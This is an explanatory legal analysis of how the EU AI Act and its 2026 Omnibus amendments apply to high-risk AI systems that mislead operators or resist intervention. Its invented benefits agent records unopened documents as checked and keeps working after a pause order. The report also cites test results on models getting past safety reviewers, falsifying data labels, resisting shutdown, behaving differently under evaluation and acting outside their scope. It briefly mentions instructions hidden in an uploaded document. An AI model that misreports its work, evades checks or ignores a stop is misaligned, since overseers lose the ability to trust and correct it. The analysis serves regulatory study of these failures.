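# AI systems that mislead operators or resist intervention: non-conformity and serious incidents under the EU AI Act

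## How the AI Act regulates high-risk systems, and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets transparency duties for some systems, and regulates the general-purpose models that many products run on. Its strictest product rules apply only to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and its provider must report serious incidents to the authorities.

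The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, but a system can give its overseers a false account of its work, or continue after they try to stop it, without harming anyone. The legal requirements in such cases depend on several concepts with different triggers, and on the date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules before they had started to apply. Lawyers call this amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Omnibus.

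### Product-safety law, applied to software

The AI Act treats AI systems as products, following the pattern of the EU laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer may sell a product throughout the Union once it has shown that the product meets common safety requirements, and national authorities police the market afterwards. Unusually for a product law, the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

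Most duties fall on providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the definitions of both. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A public body can be either. For example, a city that buys a finished system is a deployer, but if it commissions a system and runs it under its own name, it is also a provider, with heavier duties.

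Before the first sale, the provider must build the system to meet the essential requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils those requirements. For some products, this involves a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to test and certify. Among the uses in Annex III, however, only biometric systems currently come before notified bodies, according to recital 43 of the Omnibus, so the provider of a hiring or benefits tool assesses its own system.

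Providers can make that task easier by following harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical specifications that carry a presumption of conformity. These standards have come late. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law-firm bulletin, records the first one under the Act, EN 18286:2026. It covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the human oversight requirements.

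After the assessment, the provider affixes the CE marking to indicate that the system conforms. For most Annex III systems, the marking is the provider's own claim, based on what it knew at the time. Because experience in use may prove that claim wrong, the Act requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience with the system to find out whether corrective or preventive action is needed. A market surveillance authority in each Member State provides outside supervision. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which applies to systems that deployers already have and can consist simply of disabling them. If the provider later makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, it is a substantial modification and the system needs a new assessment.

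These rules apply to systems on the market or in service. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer who catches an agent falsifying its records in the laboratory has not broken the high-risk rules for that reason alone, though the same behaviour in a product that customers use could be a breach.

### Which systems count as high-risk

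Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk category. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU laws in Section A of Annex I and requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, so a feature for convenience or better performance does not qualify on that ground. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts. The Omnibus also took machinery out of Section A, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

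An AI system can also be classified as high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

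A provider may argue that its system falls in one of these areas but poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. It must document that assessment before marketing the system, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request. This exception has limited use for benefits systems, because Article 6(3) excludes any system that profiles people, and an automated evaluation of a claimant's economic situation is hard to describe as anything other than profiling. Requiring a person to approve the result does not necessarily make the system exempt either. According to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance on classification considers a system's actual influence on employment decisions, even where a person formally decides. The same reasoning applies when a caseworker approves what the software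 proposes.

### Breach, action and report

When a high-risk system misbehaves, the questions are whether it breaches a requirement, whether someone must act, and whether someone must report. People often treat these as one question, which causes much of the confusion about AI incidents in Europe.

There is a breach if the system does not meet the essential requirements, here chiefly Article 14 on human oversight, even if it has caused no harm. Similarly, a lift whose emergency stop does not work is defective from the day it leaves the factory, whether or not anyone presses the button. Under Article 20 on corrective action, the duty to act depends on what the provider knows or has reason to think about the system. Article 73 requires a serious incident report only if an incident or malfunctioning has led, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes in Article 3(49). Article 20 also contains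 a narrower duty to inform authorities of certain risks before harm occurs.

So a provider can be in breach, and have to repair its system, even when there is no serious incident to report. It must also report a death that its system played a part in, even if the system met every requirement and the provider did nothing wrong.

### The dates after the Omnibus

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III contain the high-risk rules, which cover classification, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers, deployers and other operators. Under the amended Article 113, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

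Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and to Member States being slow to set up authorities. Evidence from that summer supports this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counted only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) with a fully notified point of contact for the Act, plus three whose notifications awaited a final national decision. The Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents, due by August 2025, was still available only as the September 2025 draft.

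The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national delegations, describes the more flexible timetable the Commission had wanted. The rules would have applied early if the Commission confirmed that adequate standards and guidelines existed, and otherwise from dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and Council kept the dates but dropped the early start. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) concludes that companies should not plan on a further extension. That is prudent advice, although the legislature has already moved the dates once and could do so again.

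Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, this rule covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date may keep selling units of the same design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

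What counts as a significant change matters a great deal for AI agents. Recital 177 of the original Act equates it in substance with a substantial modification, but that term presupposes an initial conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had. Replacing the underlying model with a more capable one is probably a significant change, but it is much less clear whether routine updates are.

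### Whether the reporting duty already applies

Articles 72 and 73, on post-market monitoring and serious-incident reports, are in Chapter IX, not Chapter III, and sources disagree about when they start. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. An entry in Digital Policy Alert's legislation tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the same date for both articles as they concern Annex I systems. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the reporting duty starts with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 and August 2028.

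Under the literal wording of the amended Article 113, the earlier date is correct. The Act applies from 2 August 2026, subject to a closed list of exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. No exception mentions Chapter IX, so Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

For Annex I systems, the Omnibus brought the articles on monitoring and reporting forward by a year on paper, although it is usually described as a postponement. Digital Policy Alert describes the change the same way. The old Article 113 set 2 August 2027 as the start for Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", which was broad enough to cover monitoring and reporting. The Omnibus replaced that sentence with a narrower reference to Chapter III.

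Whatever Article 73's formal start date, nobody has to report under it until 2 December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, and only Article 6 makes a system high-risk. The Omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains Article 6, except for a paragraph on Commission guidelines. Annex III does not make systems high-risk on its own, because it takes effect through Article 6(2). In its slides on the proposal, the European Commission reasoned in the same way that duties outside the postponed sections have no practical effect "because there are not yet any entities subject to those rules". The slides have no legal force, and their example was Article 86, on the right to an explanation of individual decisions, but the reasoning carries over because the adopted text postpones the same three sections.

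Article 111(2) independently supports this conclusion. The whole Regulation, including Article 73, applies to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start only once their design changes or, for public authorities, once the 2030 deadline arrives. An Annex III system in use in October 2026 belongs to that group. The legislature also seems to have expected monitoring to begin in earnest with the high-risk rules, since the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date, to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* limits the enforcement that starts on 2 August 2026 to general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy.

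Both views are therefore partly right, and a provider should rely on Latvijas Banka's dates. A duty to report under Article 73 cannot arise before the classification rules apply.

| Rules | Start date before the Omnibus | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
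| Articles 72 and 73, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with no practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 72 and 73, Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026, with no practical effect until 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

### An invented case: the benefits agent

In this invented example, a city uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to assess claims for a means-tested benefit. The agent is meant to open the documents that claimants upload, compare them with the eligibility rules, write an assessment and update the payment file. Caseworkers can read and overrule each assessment.

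One firm sells the agent under its own name, and an unrelated firm supplies the underlying language model. The city is the deployer, the agent firm is the provider of a high-risk system under Annex III, point 5(a), and the model firm is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Because the two firms are separate undertakings, the national market surveillance authority supervises the agent, not the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The agent firm first markets the product in January 2028 and the city starts to use it that spring, so the high-risk rules apply in full and no transitional rule applies.

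In stage 1, the agent's assessments list payslips, tenancy agreements and medical certificates as checked, but the access log shows that the agent never opened some of them. Caseworkers rely on the assessments. As far as anyone knows, no claimant has received a wrong decision.

In stage 2, a supervisor notices the mismatch and tells the agent to pause, but it keeps processing claims. No household has lost money yet, and nobody knows whether the fault lies in the model, the agent firm's software or the way the city set up the system.

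In stage 3, the agent processes more claims after the instruction to pause, including one from a household that qualifies for the benefit. The agent records the proof of income as checked without opening it, finds the household ineligible and stops the payments. One member of the household can no longer afford regular medication and suffers serious harm to their health.

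## What it means for a system to undermine oversight

In the benefits case, the agent gives caseworkers a false account of which documents it opened and keeps processing claims after a supervisor tells it to pause. Both are oversight-undermining behaviour, meaning output or action that gives a system's overseers a false understanding of what it does or makes their intervention fail. The term does not come from the AI Act. It describes an effect on people, so it covers faults in ordinary code as well as behaviour that a model learned in training.

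### Misleading and resisting

A system misleads its overseers when its output or conduct gives them a false picture of its work. The simplest form is a false report, such as "payslip checked" for a payslip the agent never opened. An agent can also conceal an error, for example by estimating a claimant's income after failing to reach the tax register and leaving the failure out of its summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives interference with human supervision as one reason for testing whether a model misrepresents its work.

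A system can also mislead by behaving differently when someone tests it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of test cases and 25% of cases in use. The differential is −20 percentage points, and a provider who promised a rate of no more than 10% would pass the test but break that promise in use. A single average over both settings cannot reveal this difference, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

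A system resists when its own action makes an intervention fail. It may continue after an instruction to stop, or find another way to do what a restriction was meant to prevent. AI safety researchers have long grouped resisting with misleading. Thorstad (2026) recalls in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that in 2015 Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, and helps keep safety measures working.

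The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether a system is resisting intervention. The grading guide for answers to shutdown announcements in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tells graders to judge what a response tries to do about the shutdown. An agent has resisted if it politely accepts an order to pause and then carries on, but not if it complains and stops.

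A delay in halting is not always resistance. An agent that finishes a payment already under way before it halts, as its manual describes, is behaving as its overseers expect. But even an expected delay can be too long. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) defines loss of control inside an AI company as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. If the benefits agent needs an hour to pause and payments go out every ten minutes, the pause will come too late to stop the next several payments.

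### Borderline cases

Benefits software can go wrong in many ways without undermining oversight. A useful test of whether a failure undermines oversight is what an attentive caseworker, using the tools the provider supplied, would believe about the agent's work, and what led them to believe it.

If the agent misreads a blurred payslip but shows the figure beside a link to the document, it has made an ordinary error that the caseworker can find. A closer case is an agent that reads only the first page of a ten-page tenancy agreement and records the agreement as checked. That entry is misleading because the caseworker will believe the agent read the whole agreement, though a programmer may consider the entry true because the agent opened the file.

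Language models also fabricate, producing fluent statements that have no basis. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, and Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Few people who know they are dealing with software would believe that. An invented legal citation in a letter to a claimant is more serious, but it is an error about the law, which a caseworker can check. An invented quotation from a medical certificate undermines oversight if the agent never opened the certificate, because the quotation is also false evidence that it did.

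Automation bias is the human tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. If the agent clearly marks a certificate as unopened and the caseworker approves the assessment out of habit, the system has reported its work accurately. If the warning instead appears in small grey type on the third screen, below a large green tick, the system misleads, because the provider designed a screen that would give even a careful reader the wrong impression. Human and technical causes can both contribute. Carlucci and colleagues point out that hazards can arise from interactions between components even when no component has failed.

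An outside attack can also produce a false record. An intruder who alters the access log deceives the overseers without any output from the agent. But if a claimant hides instructions in an uploaded document, and the agent follows them and records the income as verified, the agent's own report is false. The agent has then undermined oversight, even though an outsider caused it to. The attack affects which repair the system needs and which other requirements it may breach.

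A manager who orders the agent to mark every document as checked, to clear a backlog, is misusing it to deceive colleagues, and the main fault is the manager's. The case is harder to classify if the manager tells the agent to leave "minor gaps" out of its reports and it then fails to report that proof of income is missing. The manager's instruction was careless, but the agent's reports now hide something that no reasonable caseworker would call minor. Both the instruction and the system need correcting.

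### Whether intent matters

The legal questions in this area do not depend on the system's intent. The Act, as quoted by Gardhouse and colleagues, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". Those objectives can be specified by developers or produced by training, and the definition does not require the system to have beliefs or wishes. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition of a serious incident refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", and the Commission's draft guidance interprets "malfunctioning" without making it depend on motive.

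The duties also fall on people and organisations. A market surveillance authority examining the benefits agent must decide whether the provider supplied a product that people can oversee. If the authority had to prove what the model's goals were, it would need evidence that nobody knows how to obtain reliably, and providers would benefit from using models that outsiders cannot inspect.

Words such as "misleading" and "deceptive" arguably reintroduce intent. A broken thermometer gives a false reading, but nobody would say that it deceives. On a common view, to deceive is to try to make someone believe what one knows to be false, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can know or try. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act lends this reading some support. It prohibits certain systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which suggests that the drafters associated deception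 with purpose. Developers' usage adds to the confusion. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI includes requests for unnecessary confirmation among the behaviours it tests as deceptive, although such a request may leave nobody with a false belief.

The objection is a good reason to define terms, but it does not show that the law requires a mental element. The word "purposefully" appears in one prohibition but not in the rules on human oversight, corrective action or incident reports. In EU consumer law, false information that is likely to affect a consumer's decision can make a commercial practice misleading, whatever the trader intended (Directive 2005/29/EC, Article 6). Vishwarupe and colleagues take the same approach to testing. They do not claim that models are aware in any deep sense, and they hold that a documented difference between how a model behaves in tests and in use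 limits what a provider can claim about safety, whatever causes the difference.

The cause of the behaviour still matters after an authority or provider has found it, because it helps predict whether the behaviour will recur and what will stop it. If a network delay makes the agent firm's software write "checked" before a file opens, an engineer can reproduce the fault and a patch should fix it. If training rewarded the model for reporting that work was finished, false entries may also appear for other documents and in other wording, and may become rarer when the model recognises a test. The firm may then have to retrain or replace the model, automatically compare every entry with the access log, and test under conditions close to ordinary use.

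Developers already make diagnoses of this kind. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in its coding work to models being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Clearer limits should help with that. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. If that interpretation is right, this behaviour is harder to fix, because telling the model again that the action is forbidden may achieve little.

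Under Article 99(7), whether an infringement was intentional or negligent is one factor in setting the fine. This refers to the provider's conduct, not the software's.

### False reports and ignored restrictions in tests

Developers and outside testers have observed AI systems both misleading operators and resisting intervention under controlled conditions. OpenAI's system card compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

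| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% of runs | None |
| Tried to get past a warning or access barrier | 64% of runs | 19% of runs |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task, in very hard security exercises | 55.4% of runs | None |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
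| Received a flag for serious misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% of tasks | 0.063% of tasks |

Two further tests resemble stage 1 of the benefits case. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonest reports, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting actions or checks it had not done. When a task called for a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. Apollo also found that when someone asked Astra about the labels it had falsified, it sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction.

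OpenAI chose difficult situations and ran most of these tests without the safeguards that surround its products, so the high rates do not predict how often the behaviour occurs in daily use. The last row of the table is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, had each model produce the next turn, and used an automated monitor to look for misaligned behaviour. Serious cases were rare, but the monitor flagged lower-severity behaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical low-severity cases. In a benefits office, where a caseworker relies on the word "checked", such an exaggeration could defeat the purpose of the review.

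The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises, and OpenAI published the findings in the model's card. Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and an approval step gives little protection if the system proceeds without a person's answer.

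### Continuing after a stop instruction

In the best-known experiment on shutdown, whose results Thorstad summarises, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

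The researchers had told these models to finish the problems but had not explicitly told them to let the shutdown happen. When the researchers added that instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

Critics argue that the experiment's set-up produced much of the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown proceed. It also disappeared when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Thorstad adds that the original finding came from one study of one harmless task, and that the resistance remaining after clear instructions came mostly from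 a single model.

The criticism is persuasive as an account of what the models were doing. The fall in the UK institute's test supports it, and so does Apollo's finding of no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Conflicting or incomplete instructions seem to cause much of the behaviour, and clear instructions remove most of it.

That is only partly reassuring for human oversight. A supervisor who tells the benefits agent to pause will not explain how to pause or say whether the order overrides each earlier instruction. If the agent continues because the order was ambiguous, the intervention has still failed. Although the experiments are weak evidence that models want to survive, they are much better evidence that a provider should test its stop function with the brief, imperfect instructions people give in practice.

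### Behaviour that changes under testing

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions this in its written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also trained models against scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not set. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, this training reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about that situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

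Later system cards report substantial rates, though they do not form a consistent series. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. According to the trade publication Forkast, an earlier round of Apollo's tests found rates of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5 show how much the result depends on the version, the settings and the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors.

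Test recognition also does not always appear in a model's written reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance.

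It is less certain that recognizing a test changes what models do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other studies in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, or was small at most. The effect seems real for some models and tests, but nobody can yet assume its size for a particular product.

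That uncertainty already limits what testers will conclude. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not consider those rates enough to judge it either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of an Anthropic model's alignment for the same reason.

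## Whether the behaviour breaches the human oversight requirement

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and it lists what those people must be able to do. The Omnibus postponed the article's application but left its wording unchanged, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. Although the article does not mention systems that mislead operators or resist intervention, its wording covers both the false entries in stage 1 of the benefits case and the ignored pause in stage 2. A breach is harder to prove, because one false entry or one failed pause can have several explanations, not all of which put the provider at fault under the article.

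### Effective oversight and its purpose

Article 14(1) requires that a system "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. This requirement applies to the product itself, so a system can fail it even if the provider tried hard to comply and no caseworker made a mistake. The wording covers the whole period of use, so effective oversight must remain possible after delivery.

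The Act does not define "effectively". Melanie Fink, in a commentary chapter summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), organises the requirement around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She also warns against assuming that involving a human makes decisions safer or fairer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly distinguishes taking part in decisions from overseeing them. A person whose approval is needed for every decision oversees nothing if they only approve what appears on the screen. Someone who watches a running system and can step in when needed may protect people better.

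The caseworkers in stage 1 have the authority to overrule any assessment, but they do not know what the agent did. The supervisor in stage 2 knows what is wrong and has the authority to order a halt, but the order has no effect.

Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes Fink's description of the overseer in Article 14(2) as a "fail safe". A fail-safe has to work before the damage is done, so a provider cannot rebut an alleged breach by showing that nobody has been hurt. The requirement is also limited to these risks, so an agent that records the wrong file size for a payslip has not defeated oversight in the relevant sense. A false entry about proof of income is different, because the caseworker's review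 is the main protection against a wrong decision on a household's benefit.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The benefits agent needs strong measures because it writes to the payment file without waiting for approval, and its mistakes affect people with little money to spare. A drafting aid whose text a caseworker has to retype would need much less oversight.

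### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14(4) requires the provider to give the people who oversee the system five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the benefits agent.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Stage 1: false entries | Stage 2: ignored pause |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Not met, unless staff have a workable way to compare entries with the access log | The supervisor has detected the anomaly but cannot address it |
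| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Met if the provider gave a proper warning | Little bearing |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Not met on the wider reading of "interpret" | Not met if the agent also reports that it has paused |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Met on paper | Met if staff can still reopen individual assessments |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Nobody has tried | Not met, unless another stop procedure works |

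Point (a) gives the agent firm its best defence in stage 1. The access log was accurate, and a supervisor eventually noticed that it did not match the agent's "checked" entries, so the firm could claim that monitoring worked. Whether that claim holds depends on how the supervisor found the mismatch. If the product flags every "checked" entry that has no matching file access, staff can detect the anomaly as the clause requires. If the log is a technical file that caseworkers cannot open, and the supervisor found the mismatch by chance, the people overseeing the agent had no practical way to detect it.

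Point (b) adds little, because a caseworker who is fully alert to automation bias still cannot tell a true "checked" from a false one when the two look identical. She could open every document herself, but the city bought the agent to do that work.

The meaning of "interpret" in point (c) is open to argument. The more natural reading is that people can correctly interpret an output only if they can learn from it about the facts it reports. They cannot do that with a false "checked" entry, just as they cannot with a fuel gauge that shows "full" whatever the tank contains. This reading also better fits the preventive aim of Article 14(2). On a narrower reading, caseworkers interpret "checked" correctly if they understand what it means, and the entry's falsity is a matter for the accuracy rules in Article 15. Even on that reading, the false entries would fall under point (a), because they hide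 an anomaly from the people who are supposed to detect it.

Compliance with point (e) depends largely on which procedure the provider designated as the stop. If the manual tells supervisors to type "pause" and the agent carries on, the stop does not work. If the manual instead describes a switch that cuts the agent's access to the payment file, and the supervisor typed a message out of habit, the switch may satisfy the clause. Even so, the provider should have foreseen that people will type orders to a program that answers them in sentences. If the agent replies "paused" and continues, the supervisor has no reason to use the switch.

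The stop must also bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", a phrase that Perez points out the Act does not define. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in a fixed order. The problem is milder in a benefits office, but if the agent freezes halfway through writing the month's payments, some households will get nothing. A safe halt would probably leave existing payments running, complete or cancel any half-written record, and hold new decisions for staff. It would also have to deal with instructions already sent, since stopping a model from producing more output does not cancel them.

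### The argument for breach

The case against the agent firm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A high-risk system must be one that people can oversee effectively while it is in use.
2. People can oversee a system effectively only if its reports are reliable enough to show them when to step in, and stepping in works.
3. The benefits agent's reports of its checks are unreliable, and its pause does not pause it.
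4. The agent therefore does not meet the requirement.

The first premise restates Article 14(1). The second rests on Article 14(4), which covers both information and control. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* also supports the second premise, describing mechanisms that help overseers to decide "if, when and how to intervene". A supervisor with false records does not know when to press a working stop button, and if the button is broken, the supervisor can only watch, however accurate the records are. Either failure is enough for a breach, so stage 1 breaches the requirement even without stage 2.

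On this argument, the agent can breach the human oversight requirement without causing harm. If it filed false entries for a year and none of them changed a decision, it would still be in breach for the whole year.

Most disputes will concern the third premise, because it is a claim about what kind of product the agent is, based on what the agent did on certain occasions.

### Objections to finding a breach

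Article 14 governs how a system is "designed and developed", and requires the design to allow effective oversight in use. One bad output does not make a bad design, as a provider could argue, but the agent's outputs are evidence of whether the design meets that requirement. If the agent firm let the language model write "checked" without linking the word to the access log, the false entries result from a design decision, and the system will produce more of them.

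*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to what an agent has done is not effective enough on its own, Article 14 obliges providers to design for oversight that anticipates what the agent will do. In the benefits office, that could mean showing staff each planned change to the payment file before the agent makes it.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers some flexibility in applying the list in Article 14(4), but it does not qualify the basic requirement in Article 14(1). For a tool that only ranks documents and cannot act, closing the window may be enough to meet the stop requirement. The phrase would also excuse a provider from explaining every internal step of a model. It does little to excuse the benefits agent's main defects, because they are easy to fix. Ordinary software can block the "checked" label unless the log shows that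 the agent opened the file.

Article 8(1) raises a more serious difficulty because compliance takes into account a system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". No developer can yet guarantee that a language model will report its own work truthfully. Perez cites a UK AI Security Institute report of July 2026 in which every frontier model tested tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it. The firm might argue that if nobody can do better, it has done all that the law requires.

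The state-of-the-art clause in Article 8 affects how demanding a requirement is, but it does not exempt products that cannot meet it. When EU legislators have wanted such a concession, they have written it into the law. Under the 2006 Machinery Directive, where the state of the art puts some safety objectives out of reach, manufacturers must approach them as far as possible. The AI Act has no equivalent provision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also treats technical limits as a reason to keep a product off the market. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements.

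The objection is also wrong because it considers only the model, while the Act regulates the whole system. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the account must carry it out. Engineers have known for decades how to stop such a program from acting on a request, whatever the model writes. They can revoke the program's password, close the account or cut the connection. The state of the art therefore does not justify an agent that cannot be stopped.

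The firm has a partial excuse for some false reports, because no established technique can reliably test certain claims an agent makes about its own work. For example, a log can show that the agent opened a ten-page medical certificate, but not that it gave proper weight to page seven. The firm can still avoid the problem by displaying "opened", which it can verify, and leaving a caseworker to judge the certificate.

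There is also no agreed benchmark yet for meeting this requirement. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, had not reached public enquiry in early 2026, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish it by the end of the year. Until then, providers and authorities will have to argue from general engineering practice.

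Finally, the firm may argue that the city is at fault. Article 14(3) lets a provider rely on measures that the deployer carries out, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes the provider as responsible for design and the deployer as responsible for organising oversight in practice. Suppose the firm used the manual to instruct the city to compare entries against the log daily, supplied the tool for it, and warned that entries were otherwise unreliable. If the city never ran the comparison, the agent may well conform, and the fault lies in how the city used it.

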